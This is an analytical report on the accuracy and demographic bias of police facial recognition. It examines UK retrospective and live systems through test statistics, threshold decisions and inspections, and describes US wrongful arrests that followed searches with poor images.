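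The factor of 100 is also imprecise. The laboratory gives the rate for white women as 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A standard error as large as the rate would arise if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive in the group. With a few more white women in the study, the ratio could easily have been 50 or several hundred. It is much more certain that a large gap exists, because the difference between white volunteers and the other two groups was highly significant.

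The standard error for Black women was 2.6 points. There were 60 of them, with roughly ten pictures each. If each picture had the same independent chance of a false match, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The larger figure suggests that some women's pictures produced false matches repeatedly, while other women's produced few or none. Being a Black woman would then be only a rough marker for whatever the algorithm responded to in the faces it repeatedly mismatched. The published tables give results only by group, so they do not show what the affected women had in common.

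A high threshold also affects groups unevenly. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate was 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. For Black men it was 83.0%, so the system missed about one in six of them, compared with one in a hundred Asian men. The gap between Black men and Black women at this threshold narrowly missed statistical significance.

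### Who bears the harm

A false match in a retrospective search harms somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect in a stranger's crime. It does no direct harm to the unidentified person in the probe image. People in the gallery need not have a criminal record. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the custody images include many people who were never charged. In 2026 inspectors also found searchable images that forces should have deleted under the existing rules.

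Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so the mix of people the police search for affects who appears on candidate lists. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for a set of probes with the same ethnic and sex profile as people arrested in England and Wales. The first column below shows that profile, calculated from the arrest numbers the laboratory cites.

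| Group | Share of probes | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With the threshold, white men become more underrepresented among false candidates relative to their share of the probes, while Black people and Asian men become more overrepresented. The threshold also reduces the number of false candidates in every group, but by far more for white men than for Black women. In 1,000 non-mated searches without a threshold, the top candidate would be a Black woman about 40 times and a white man about 470 times. At 0.70, only about 130 of the searches return anybody, and the numbers fall to roughly 12 for Black women and 38 for white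 men.

The laboratory concludes that the choice of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of false top candidates when each group had the same number of probes, and 9% when the probes matched the profile of arrests. But 9% is still about nine times their share of those probes. Part of that excess comes from the test gallery, which was one-sixth Black women, a far larger share than in a gallery with the arrest profile.

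### From 180,000 images to 19 million

Sources give different sizes for the real gallery. The Home Office gave a figure of approximately 19 million images in December 2025, and Wilding and Boffey write of more than 19 million. POST gives over 16.5 million "facial records", a figure Russell Webster repeats on his criminal justice blog. The lower figure may be older, or it may count something other than images, since one person can have several images. The Home Office runs the database, so its figure is probably the better count of images. By either count, the gallery is about 100 times larger than the one in the test.

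As an illustration, suppose that every comparison carries the same small, independent chance of a false match. An FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images then implies a false match rate of about one in 6.6 million, and the gallery-size formula gives, for 19 million images,

FPIR = 1 − (1 − 0.027)^(19,000,000 / 180,000) ≈ 94%

Nearly every search for a person who was not in the database would return at least one stranger, and the average search would return about three.

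The real figure could be much lower. The six groups had different rates, and applying the formula to each group separately gives almost 100% for Black women and Asian men, about 35% for Black men and 10% for white women. If each group accounted for the same number of searches, the average would be less than 60%. Differences between individuals within a group would lower it further.

The real gallery is not balanced either. If its demographic profile matched that of the arrests, it would contain around 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. The laboratory found no false positives for white men at 0.80, but it ran only about 840 non-mated searches for them, too few to extrapolate a rate of zero to the real gallery. The true rate may be one in several thousand, which would matter a great deal in a gallery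 with 13 million images of white men.

The results may also not hold for poor photographs. The laboratory required every probe to be in focus, with the whole face visible and the eyes open. After cropping, each picture had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses in some of the pictures, and the lighting varied, but the test included none of the surveillance footage that police often search with. All the volunteers' pictures also came from one collection in 2022, whereas a custody photograph may be many years older than the probe.

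Blur and low resolution tend to lower the scores of genuine pairs, so the TPIR of 99.0% at 0.80 probably does not hold for a frame from a shop's camera. Their effect on strangers' scores is harder to predict. The laboratory notes that both ranges of scores can change with image quality, and that operators may have to adjust the threshold. The error rates available to police chiefs, though precise, covered only good photographs, and most of the images they used were of lower quality.

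The software sometimes failed even on good photographs. In a few probes, a small face in the background caused a false recognition, and in others the software could not find the eyes. To handle such cases, the testers marked the eyes by hand in 28 probes and ran the search again, as police operators can. Two of the volunteers were identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of genuine pairs, and the laboratory left that comparison out of its analysis of non-mated searches.

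### The threshold goes up and comes down

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The inspectorate that later reviewed the episode gives slightly different dates. According to Biometric Update's summary of its review, the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month.

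According to the council's documents, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% before the change to 14% after it. At the 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office reports, the number of searches with a potential match would fall from 14,000 a month to 3,500.

Nobody has published how many of the missing results were correct, and the percentages alone are not enough to work this out. They fit two opposite situations, shown here with invented numbers for 1,000 searches.

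| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A: 150 of the people are in the gallery** | | |
| Searches that return the right person | 149 | 138 |
| Searches that return only strangers | 411 | 2 |
| **Case B: 600 of the people are in the gallery** | | |
| Searches that return the right person | 540 | 140 |
| Searches that return only strangers | 20 | 0 |

In both cases the share of searches with a result falls from 56% to 14%. In case A the police lose 11 real leads and avoid 409 false ones, which would make the complaints hard to defend. In case B they lose 400 real leads, and the higher threshold would have severely harmed investigations. Case A resembles the laboratory's results, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered TPIR by only 7 points. We would expect case B if most police images were so poor that genuine pairs scored just above the lower threshold.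 The actual losses may lie anywhere between the two cases.

Forces could have measured how many real matches the higher threshold lost, at least for crimes that police went on to solve. They could have taken old cases in which other evidence had since established who the person was, and run the images from those cases at both settings.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office has said that at the operational setting the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of the test's mated searches, which fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. If the threshold was that low before the 2024 change, the 56% is also evidence against the scaled-up FPIR of 94%, because at that rate nearly all searches would have returned somebody. The comparison is loose, since the documents may count only matches that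 an operator considered plausible.

### The argument over leads

Police defend the lower threshold first by pointing to how useful a lead can be. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the tool and typically minutes with it. It also describes the case of a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Facial recognition on camera images helped officers arrest him within 48 hours, and he is now serving a life sentence. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a 2026 press release from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, adds that searching the database benefits privacy because forces have less need to publish suspects' pictures in the media.

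On this view, missing a match is worse than returning a false candidate, because a missed match may leave a violent offender free, while an operator needs only a few moments to deal with a false candidate. Forces complained that with the higher threshold "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office stresses that trained people check every result before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches to the council.

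Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that false matches use up police time. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accepts that retrospective searches may have a place if the law limits them as it does DNA and fingerprints. But it objects to searches at "biased settings" against millions of images that it says the police hold unlawfully.

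The police are right that a missed match has victims too, and the laboratory's figures for Black men at 0.90 show that a high threshold does not affect all groups equally. But their case depends heavily on the human check, which the laboratory did not test. The check is also difficult, because a search of 19 million images picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the probe, and a blurred probe gives the reviewer little to tell them apart. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence, because many forces keep and audit their search records poorly. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

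### Publication and the inspection of 2026

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had received the warning. Its summary described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of relevant research. The department said police had reissued their guidance and training. It also asked the inspectorate to examine how forces used the tool.

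Earlier in 2025, the same inspectorate had told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, it wanted them to search the available databases before closing any investigation that had a suitable image. Such a rule would add many searches, which would produce more false candidates.

For the new inspection, inspectors visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. Their report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, came out in November. It describes the searches as a valuable tool when officers use them properly, but finds weaknesses in the human checking of results. LBC quotes its finding that some investigators did not know that a result was only intelligence and needed further inquiries. Inspectors found a small number of cases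 in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds of the 779 database users who answered a Home Office survey could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third of officers did not know that a match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification. The respondents were only 13% of eligible users and may not be typical.

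The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch points to earlier wrongful arrests after facial recognition, including a man whom police held for nine hours. An individual case does not show whether a different threshold would have prevented the match unless the probe image, the candidate's score and the threshold used at the time are also known.

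### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen Idemia's MBSS algorithm to replace Cognitec's, and in December 2025 it expected to start operational tests early in 2026. In November 2026 LBC described the new algorithm as still on trial, and Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to make it available to police in 2027. The inspectorate wants a new national facial recognition system by December 2027. Until the change, forces continue to search with the Cognitec algorithm, at a threshold the public does not know.

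The government has also promised a law that would require police to show, through independent testing, that their systems do not discriminate by age, sex or race. The law's effect will depend on the settings and photographs used in the tests. The Home Office says that forces can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. For false positives, the old algorithm already had such settings, with no significant differences between groups at 0.85 and no false positives at 0.90. Police rejected a higher threshold because they lost matches, so the new algorithm will solve their problem only if it still finds people in poor images at a threshold high enough to avoid false matches.

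The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has audited five police forces and recommends that police regularly check accuracy and set standards for image quality, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. A minimum standard would exclude some probe images for which nobody has measured an error rate. It would also prevent searches when a poor image is the only lead.

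## Live facial recognition in Essex and two tests of one system

Essex Police has used live facial recognition since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Two tests of this software came out in March 2026. One used video recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022, and the other used actors who walked past the Essex cameras in the street. At the same threshold, the software recognised 89% of people on a watchlist in the first test and 50.7% in the second. Some explanations for the gap fit the evidence better than others, but none is certain.

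### How a camera van searches a crowd

The police park a marked van and point its cameras at a stretch of street. The software finds each passing face in successive video frames and keeps that face's best score against the watchlist. When it raises an alert, an operator compares the face in the video with the watchlist picture before any officer stops the person. Unlike travellers at a passport gate, passers-by are not asked to stand still or face the camera.

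Essex Police draws up a new watchlist for each deployment, averaging about 2,000 images. It may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under court orders and missing people at risk. Some images come from police records and others from the families of missing people, so their quality varies.

### A threshold from another company's test

In its 2025 equality assessment, Essex Police said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to get similar false positive rates across groups. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of a different algorithm, made by NEC and used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Thresholds do not carry over between companies' software, so a setting that is safe for NEC's algorithm may not be safe for Corsight's.

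The force never ran its cameras at the borrowed figure. Jennings (2026) writes in *Equality impact assessment*, a later version of the same document, that every deployment used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100. The force had tried the software on its own officers for two days in July 2024, recorded no false positives at 45, and then set the threshold ten points higher.

The force also relied on figures from its supplier, Corsight, which cited NIST false match rates of between 5 and 11 in 10,000 for Black and white men and women and claimed the smallest gap between groups of any algorithm. NIST held no information to support these figures, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Even if the figures are correct, no camera van could use the match threshold they describe. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a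 watchlist of 2,000 images would produce an alert for about 86% of innocent passers-by, if the comparisons were independent. A live system needs a much stricter threshold, at which the differences between groups may change. The figures also leave out missed matches, which later became the main point of dispute.

### Four false alerts and a pause

The first false alert came in Southend in October 2024, when officers approached someone who was not the person on the watchlist. Somebody had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. Corsight changed the software to reject such images, but on 18 August 2025 another very small file (1.9 kilobytes) got through and caused a second false alert. Five days later, a better picture produced a third, with a score of 55.19, barely above the threshold.

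The fourth error, on 26 August, is harder to explain. The watchlist picture showed a missing child in profile, and the file was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended minimum. The score was 75.46, so none of the thresholds the force was considering would have prevented the alert. Essex Police attributes all four errors to poor-quality images. That fits the two tiny files well, but a large file can still show a face from an unsuitable angle, which a check on file size or pixel count would not catch.

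Deployments stopped the same day. Jennings links the pause to the three August alerts, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) links it to the Cambridge study, which had found that the software recognised some groups more often than others. Both may have contributed. During the pause, Corsight raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist.

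The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit it had carried out the previous November. The regulator found a reasonable level of data protection compliance, but told the force to "reduce the risks" of inaccuracy and bias before using the cameras again.

### Two tests at one threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused video from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. The 401 volunteers in the video were the same people whose pictures the laboratory used to test the national custody-image search. They had mixed with the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each, and staff had scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to log every walk. The laboratory ran the video through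 Corsight's software, using the roughly 180,000 custody images from the earlier test as the watchlist.

At a threshold of 55, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89.3%. Seven false alerts gave a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.17%. Since no force uses such a large watchlist, the laboratory divided this rate by 10 and by 100, giving 0.017% (1 in 5,700) for a watchlist of 18,000 images and 0.002% (1 in 57,000) for one of 1,800.

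These false positive rates depend heavily on one person. The seven alerts involved only three volunteers, one of them a Black woman. The laboratory averaged each person's error rate, so an average of 0.83% for 60 Black women means that she set off a false alert on about half of her walks and accounts for roughly five of the seven alerts. Without her, the rate for 18,000 images would have been about 1 in 20,000. Dividing by the size of the watchlist gives a reasonable average, but her own risk depends on whether the few people she resembles are on the list that day.

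Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system in use by sending 188 actors past the force's cameras in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
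| Participants | 401 | 188 |
| Walks or observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| Cameras | Other forces' cameras, with the video processed later | The Essex cameras, during a deployment |
| TPIR at a threshold of 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| TPIR for Black people compared with white people | 3 points higher | about 10 points higher |

If 100 people on a watchlist walked past the cameras, the software would miss 11 of them at the laboratory's rate and 49 at the Cambridge rate. In its account of the two studies, Essex Police says that both showed performance "at a high level" and does not mention the 50.7%.

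### What could explain the gap

The threshold cannot explain the difference, because both figures are for a threshold of 55. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because each test included thousands of walks. The software may have found fewer of the faces in Chelmsford, or found them but given them lower scores.

Earlier, after the first false alert in Southend, officers replayed the day's video with the same watchlist at a threshold of 40. The live system had flagged five people, one of them wrongly. The replay flagged the same five and four more who looked like people on the watchlist, although nobody confirmed their identities. If all four were genuine matches, the live system had found four of eight, close to the Cambridge rate. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised the TPIR only from 89.3% to 95.4%. One day is a tiny sample, but it suggests that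 the Essex cameras often recorded usable faces that scored between 40 and 55. The Cambridge researchers also recommended a lower threshold, which would help only if many of the missed actors had scored not far below 55.

It is less clear why genuine scores would be lower in Essex. The laboratory's volunteers had favourable conditions in several ways. Their watchlist portraits were custody-style photographs taken on the day of the walks, so nobody had aged, gained weight or grown a beard. The organisers told them to walk normally, not to look down at a phone as they approached, and not to bunch into a large group. Every day was bright and sunny. But some volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses, and they walked among real crowds, estimated at 24,000 to 38,000 people on each London day.

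Conditions clearly affect the TPIR. Even with the same instructions and good weather, the laboratory's figure ranged from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% on another at Piccadilly Circus. The difference was statistically significant, though different volunteers took part on different days. But it was only 9 points, while the gap between the two tests was 39. Conditions in Chelmsford would have to differ from those on the sunny London days far more than those days differed from one another to explain that gap. February light, scarves and hoods could all have contributed. The Cambridge team recorded obstructions of the face, but only to see whether they explained the differences between groups.

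The cameras may also explain the difference. The 2022 video came from equipment that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces had set up, while the Cambridge figure reflects any weakness in how Essex placed and adjusted its own. Jennings lists new wide lenses and easier management of camera settings among the changes made during the pause. This suggests that the earlier set-up could be improved, but does not show how much it had worsened the results.

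The software version, the actors' poses and the density of the crowd are only guesses at what caused the difference. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, and Corsight may have supplied a different version to Essex in February 2025. Live software also has to keep up with incoming video, whereas the laboratory could take longer to process its recordings. Saving the Chelmsford video and running it through Apollo 4 offline would separate these causes. If the TPIR stayed near 50%, the cause would lie in the images, and if it rose to 89%, in the software or the live equipment. In November 2025, a county Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised Essex Police to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed.

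### Why only one test found a significant difference between ethnic groups

Both tests found that the software recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than white people. Cambridge called the difference statistically significant and the laboratory did not. The laboratory had the larger sample, including 111 Black and 168 white volunteers, so a small sample does not explain its result. It measured a smaller gap of 3.2 points (90.8% for Black people and 87.6% for white people), with a standard error of about 2.1 points. In Chelmsford the gap was about 10 points, according to Jennings. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that the system was 27% more likely to identify Black people than others, which would be a gap of about 13 points at an overall rate of 50.7%.

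The same difference in scores can produce both results. Suppose genuine scores follow a bell curve, and the curve for Black people is a quarter of a standard deviation higher than for white people. If the threshold is in the middle of the curve for white people, the software recognises 50% of them and 60% of Black people. If better images move both curves up until it recognises 88% of white people, it recognises 92% of Black people. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4 because fewer people now score close to the threshold. With a standard error of 2.1 points, a test would miss a true gap of 4 points about half the time.

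The laboratory did find a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 40, where the rates were 97.4% for Black people, 95.6% for Asian people and 94.2% for white people. But it ran many such tests without correcting for the number of tests, so a single result that barely reached significance is weak evidence. Part of the gap may also come from the schedule, because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest TPIR.

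The Cambridge result also has a weakness, because its 536 observations of Black participants came from perhaps 45 actors, who each walked past about a dozen times. If a camera misses somebody once because of a beard or a habit of looking down, it will probably miss the same person again. Treating every walk as independent would therefore overstate how certain the difference is.

A higher TPIR for Black people means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person, not that the cameras stop more innocent Black people. Bland thinks this difference warrants further investigation. For a missing person, being recognised is usually a benefit. Wilding and Booth mention that the cause may be that Corsight trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces, but nobody has confirmed this.

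The evidence is thinner on false alerts, which affect people who are not on the list. Four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up 23.8% of the observations. If the errors were independent, four or more of the six would be Black by chance about 3% of the time. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as calling the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

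The laboratory's results at lower thresholds show a similar pattern. At 40, with 180,000 images on the watchlist, the FPIR was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. At 55, the rates were 0.83% and zero, but so few people had false alerts that the difference was not statistically significant. The laboratory considers the algorithm equitable at this setting, but seven alerts are too few to tell whether the rates are equal. Black women also had a slightly lower TPIR than average, so the software does not simply give all Black people higher scores.

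### Why the force stayed at 55

Cambridge had recommended a lower threshold, which would find more of the people on the watchlist and might narrow the gap between groups. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised Essex Police against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. A threshold of 51 would raise the TPIR by 1.7 points and the FPIR by 0.23 points, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. The force kept the threshold at 55.

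Both of Taylor's numbers come from the laboratory's test, and neither fits Essex well. The 0.23 points apply to a watchlist of 180,000 images. For Essex's watchlist of 2,000, the increase would be about 1 in 39,000, or slightly less than one extra false alert in a typical deployment of 34,000 faces. The gain of 1.7 points comes from video in which the software already recognised nearly nine people in ten. If the software misses about half of the wanted people in Essex at a threshold of 55, and many of them score just below it, a lower threshold could find far more of them. A calculation with the Chelmsford results would have been more relevant to the force's decision, though the risk to Black women at lower thresholds would still count against lowering it.

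### False alerts per face and per alert

By February 2026, the Essex cameras had counted 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, with 350 positive alerts and four false ones. The next table compares these figures with POST's for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25.

| | Essex | Metropolitan Police |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 4 | 10 |
| As a share of faces | 0.00015% | 0.0003% |
| As a share of alerts | 1.1% | 0.5% |

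Essex looks twice as accurate as London when false alerts are measured as a share of faces scanned, but half as accurate when they are measured as a share of all alerts. The London cameras raised an alert for about one face in 1,600, and the Essex cameras for one in 7,400. Where more wanted people walk past, true alerts make up a larger share of the total, even if the software is no less likely to flag innocent people by mistake. The share of faces is the relevant figure for a passer-by, while the share of alerts is relevant to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert.

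Essex Police makes a similar error on its public website, where it puts the chance of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equates this to fewer than one in 57,000 faces. One in 57,000 is about 0.002%, a hundred times lower. The 0.2% resembles the laboratory's result for 180,000 images.

At the laboratory's rate, scanning 2.6 million faces against a watchlist of 2,000 should have produced about 50 false alerts, but there were only four. If scores are generally lower in the street, that could explain both the low number of false alerts and the low TPIR, because strangers and wanted people would both reach the threshold less often. The laboratory's balanced watchlist also had a much larger share of Black people than one drawn from a mostly white population would have, and the laboratory's estimate rests largely on one woman.

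Police records may also omit some errors. For 16 deployments, the Essex Police website lists 145 alerts, all marked positive, but only 118 positive interventions. If officers did not stop everybody who set off an alert, some identifications were based only on the operator's judgement. One entry lists an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert, and the force does not explain the discrepancy.

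Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. A company announcement claims no false matches in 353,000 scans. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the company also claims dozens of arrests. This is too few scans to show that the new settings work better, because at the old rate of about one false alert in 650,000 faces, the chance of seeing none would have been 58%.

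Over a longer period, British live recognition has improved. False alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but true alerts have been the majority every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. Use has also grown, and 2024 and 2025 account for 10.3 million of the 13.3 million faces scanned since 2015. The Home Office credits the cameras with more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025. These totals, too, leave out the wanted people the cameras missed.

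### Accuracy requirements and the Rite Aid case

Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, suggests the FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. This would allow up to 34 false alerts in a typical Essex deployment. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including most remote face recognition, to be appropriately accurate and to come with instructions that state their level of accuracy. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties for such systems until 2 December 2027.

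Shops have caused harm with face recognition systems that were tested far less than those of the British police. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in many of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that staff confronted customers after false matches, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

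## Wrongful arrests in the United States after searches with poor images

Rite Aid's false matches led to confrontations and bans, but when American police act on a false match, the person can spend months in jail. Police arrested Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps for crimes committed far from their homes, after software flagged their photographs as resembling a suspect's. Evidence such as time cards, bank records and a witness's remark contradicted the matches. Most of the details come from lawsuits and press reports, so they are largely one side's account, and no trial has tested them.

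### Robert Dillon and the photographed screen

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him, and security cameras filmed him. Dillon, who catches crabs for a living, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, represents Dillon and sets out its allegations in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

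A police officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the footage. The lawyers believe these photographs were used as the probe instead of frames exported from the video. The man's face in the footage was already low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing the screen added glare, distorted the colours and lost more detail. Police could have avoided this by exporting the video.

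A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for the smaller force, but it isn't certain which system he used. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original version of the lawsuit, described the office as a user of FACES, a database run by the sheriff of Pinellas County. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* states that FACES misidentified Dillon, but in the amended complaint the lawyers list it as one of several systems available to the office and write only that the sergeant used "an FRT database". FACES runs algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, and in 2022 it held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and Florida driving licence photographs.

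The lead investigator noted on 15 December that the search had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, and phoned him the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator said he was convinced. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager picked Dillon's photograph and wrote that she was 100% sure.

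The manager had also told police that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. A search of number plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. That proves little on its own, since he could have come in another car. According to the lawyers, the investigator's warrant request included the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the remark about a regular customer. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, although police had known nearly all the evidence against the match since January. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

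The scar's absence from the picture doesn't prove much, because a scar may not show in a dark, coarse image. Software that shrinks every face to a small square might miss it even in a better picture. A person could have looked for it in the original video, but the lawyers allege that nobody did.

Jacksonville Beach police have said only that prosecutors decide whether to issue a warrant. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff and a defendant in the lawsuit, said that if someone brought him a face match as the sole grounds for an arrest, he "would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office called the officer's decision wrong and said that search results are never "matches".

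### Jalil Richardson and Angela Lipps

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store parking lot, then learned it was stolen. Investigators at the same sheriff's office ran a facial recognition search using surveillance footage from the lot. The software flagged a man named Richardson as an 85% match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the thief sold the car. The article doesn't name the software or the gallery it searched.

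The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest. The sheriff's office disputes that the match decided the case. It told a local broadcaster that its detectives use every available resource and that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox". The part of the statement that Reason quotes includes no other evidence against him.

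Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota when federal marshals arrested her in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo. Accounts differ on the source of the image used in the facial recognition search. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, it came from surveillance video of a woman who used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums. Wendela, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, instead links it to a fake ID used in the thefts, not to a confirmed image of the thief. If police searched with a picture from a fake ID, the image may have been sharp, and even a correct match might have identified only someone whose photograph the thief had used.

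An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. This suggests that the software searched images collected from the web. Biometric Update found no report that named the software, but West Fargo police were testing Clearview AI in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the company claims to hold more than 70 billion face images from the internet.

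A Fargo detective then appears to have compared the suspect with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. This comparison could show only that the two women looked alike, which was why the software had already picked Lipps. Her lawyers allege that she did not resemble the woman in the footage and that no witness from the banks had identified her. The case ended because her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She left jail on Christmas Eve after nearly six months, and lost her home and car.

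Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said that prosecutors had found enough evidence for charges, and that "the system isn't perfect". Prosecutors dismissed the case but can refile the charges, and Zibolski said in March 2026 that the investigation would continue. In September, Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she claims police treated the match as probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest, without corroborating it.

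### From a poor probe to a convincing lookalike

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes the fine differences between one face and another. Low resolution has a similar effect, and enlarging a tiny face to the network's input size does not restore the detail. The network still produces a full embedding, but computes it from whatever is left, such as the outline of the head, the hair and the shadows, which many people share. The probe's similarity to other pictures of the same person therefore falls, and may no longer be clearly higher than its similarity to pictures of strangers.

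How much a poor probe image matters depends on the gallery. Suppose that strangers' scores against a probe follow a bell curve. Suppose also that a sharp probe scores 8 standard deviations above the strangers' average against the right person's photograph, and a poor one scores 5.

| | Gallery of 10,000 images | Gallery of 38.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Typical highest score of a stranger | 3.9 | 5.5 |
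| Strangers expected to score above 8 | almost none | almost none |
| Strangers expected to score above 5 | 0.003 | 11 |

The sharp probe ranks the right person first in both galleries. The poor probe would almost certainly rank him first among 10,000 images, but among 38.5 million about eleven strangers would rank above him. If the culprit is not in the gallery, a search without a threshold still returns the stranger who scored 5.5, who may look very much like him. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, and blur can also change the strangers' scores, so these figures only illustrate why a large gallery and a poor image are worse together than either is alone.

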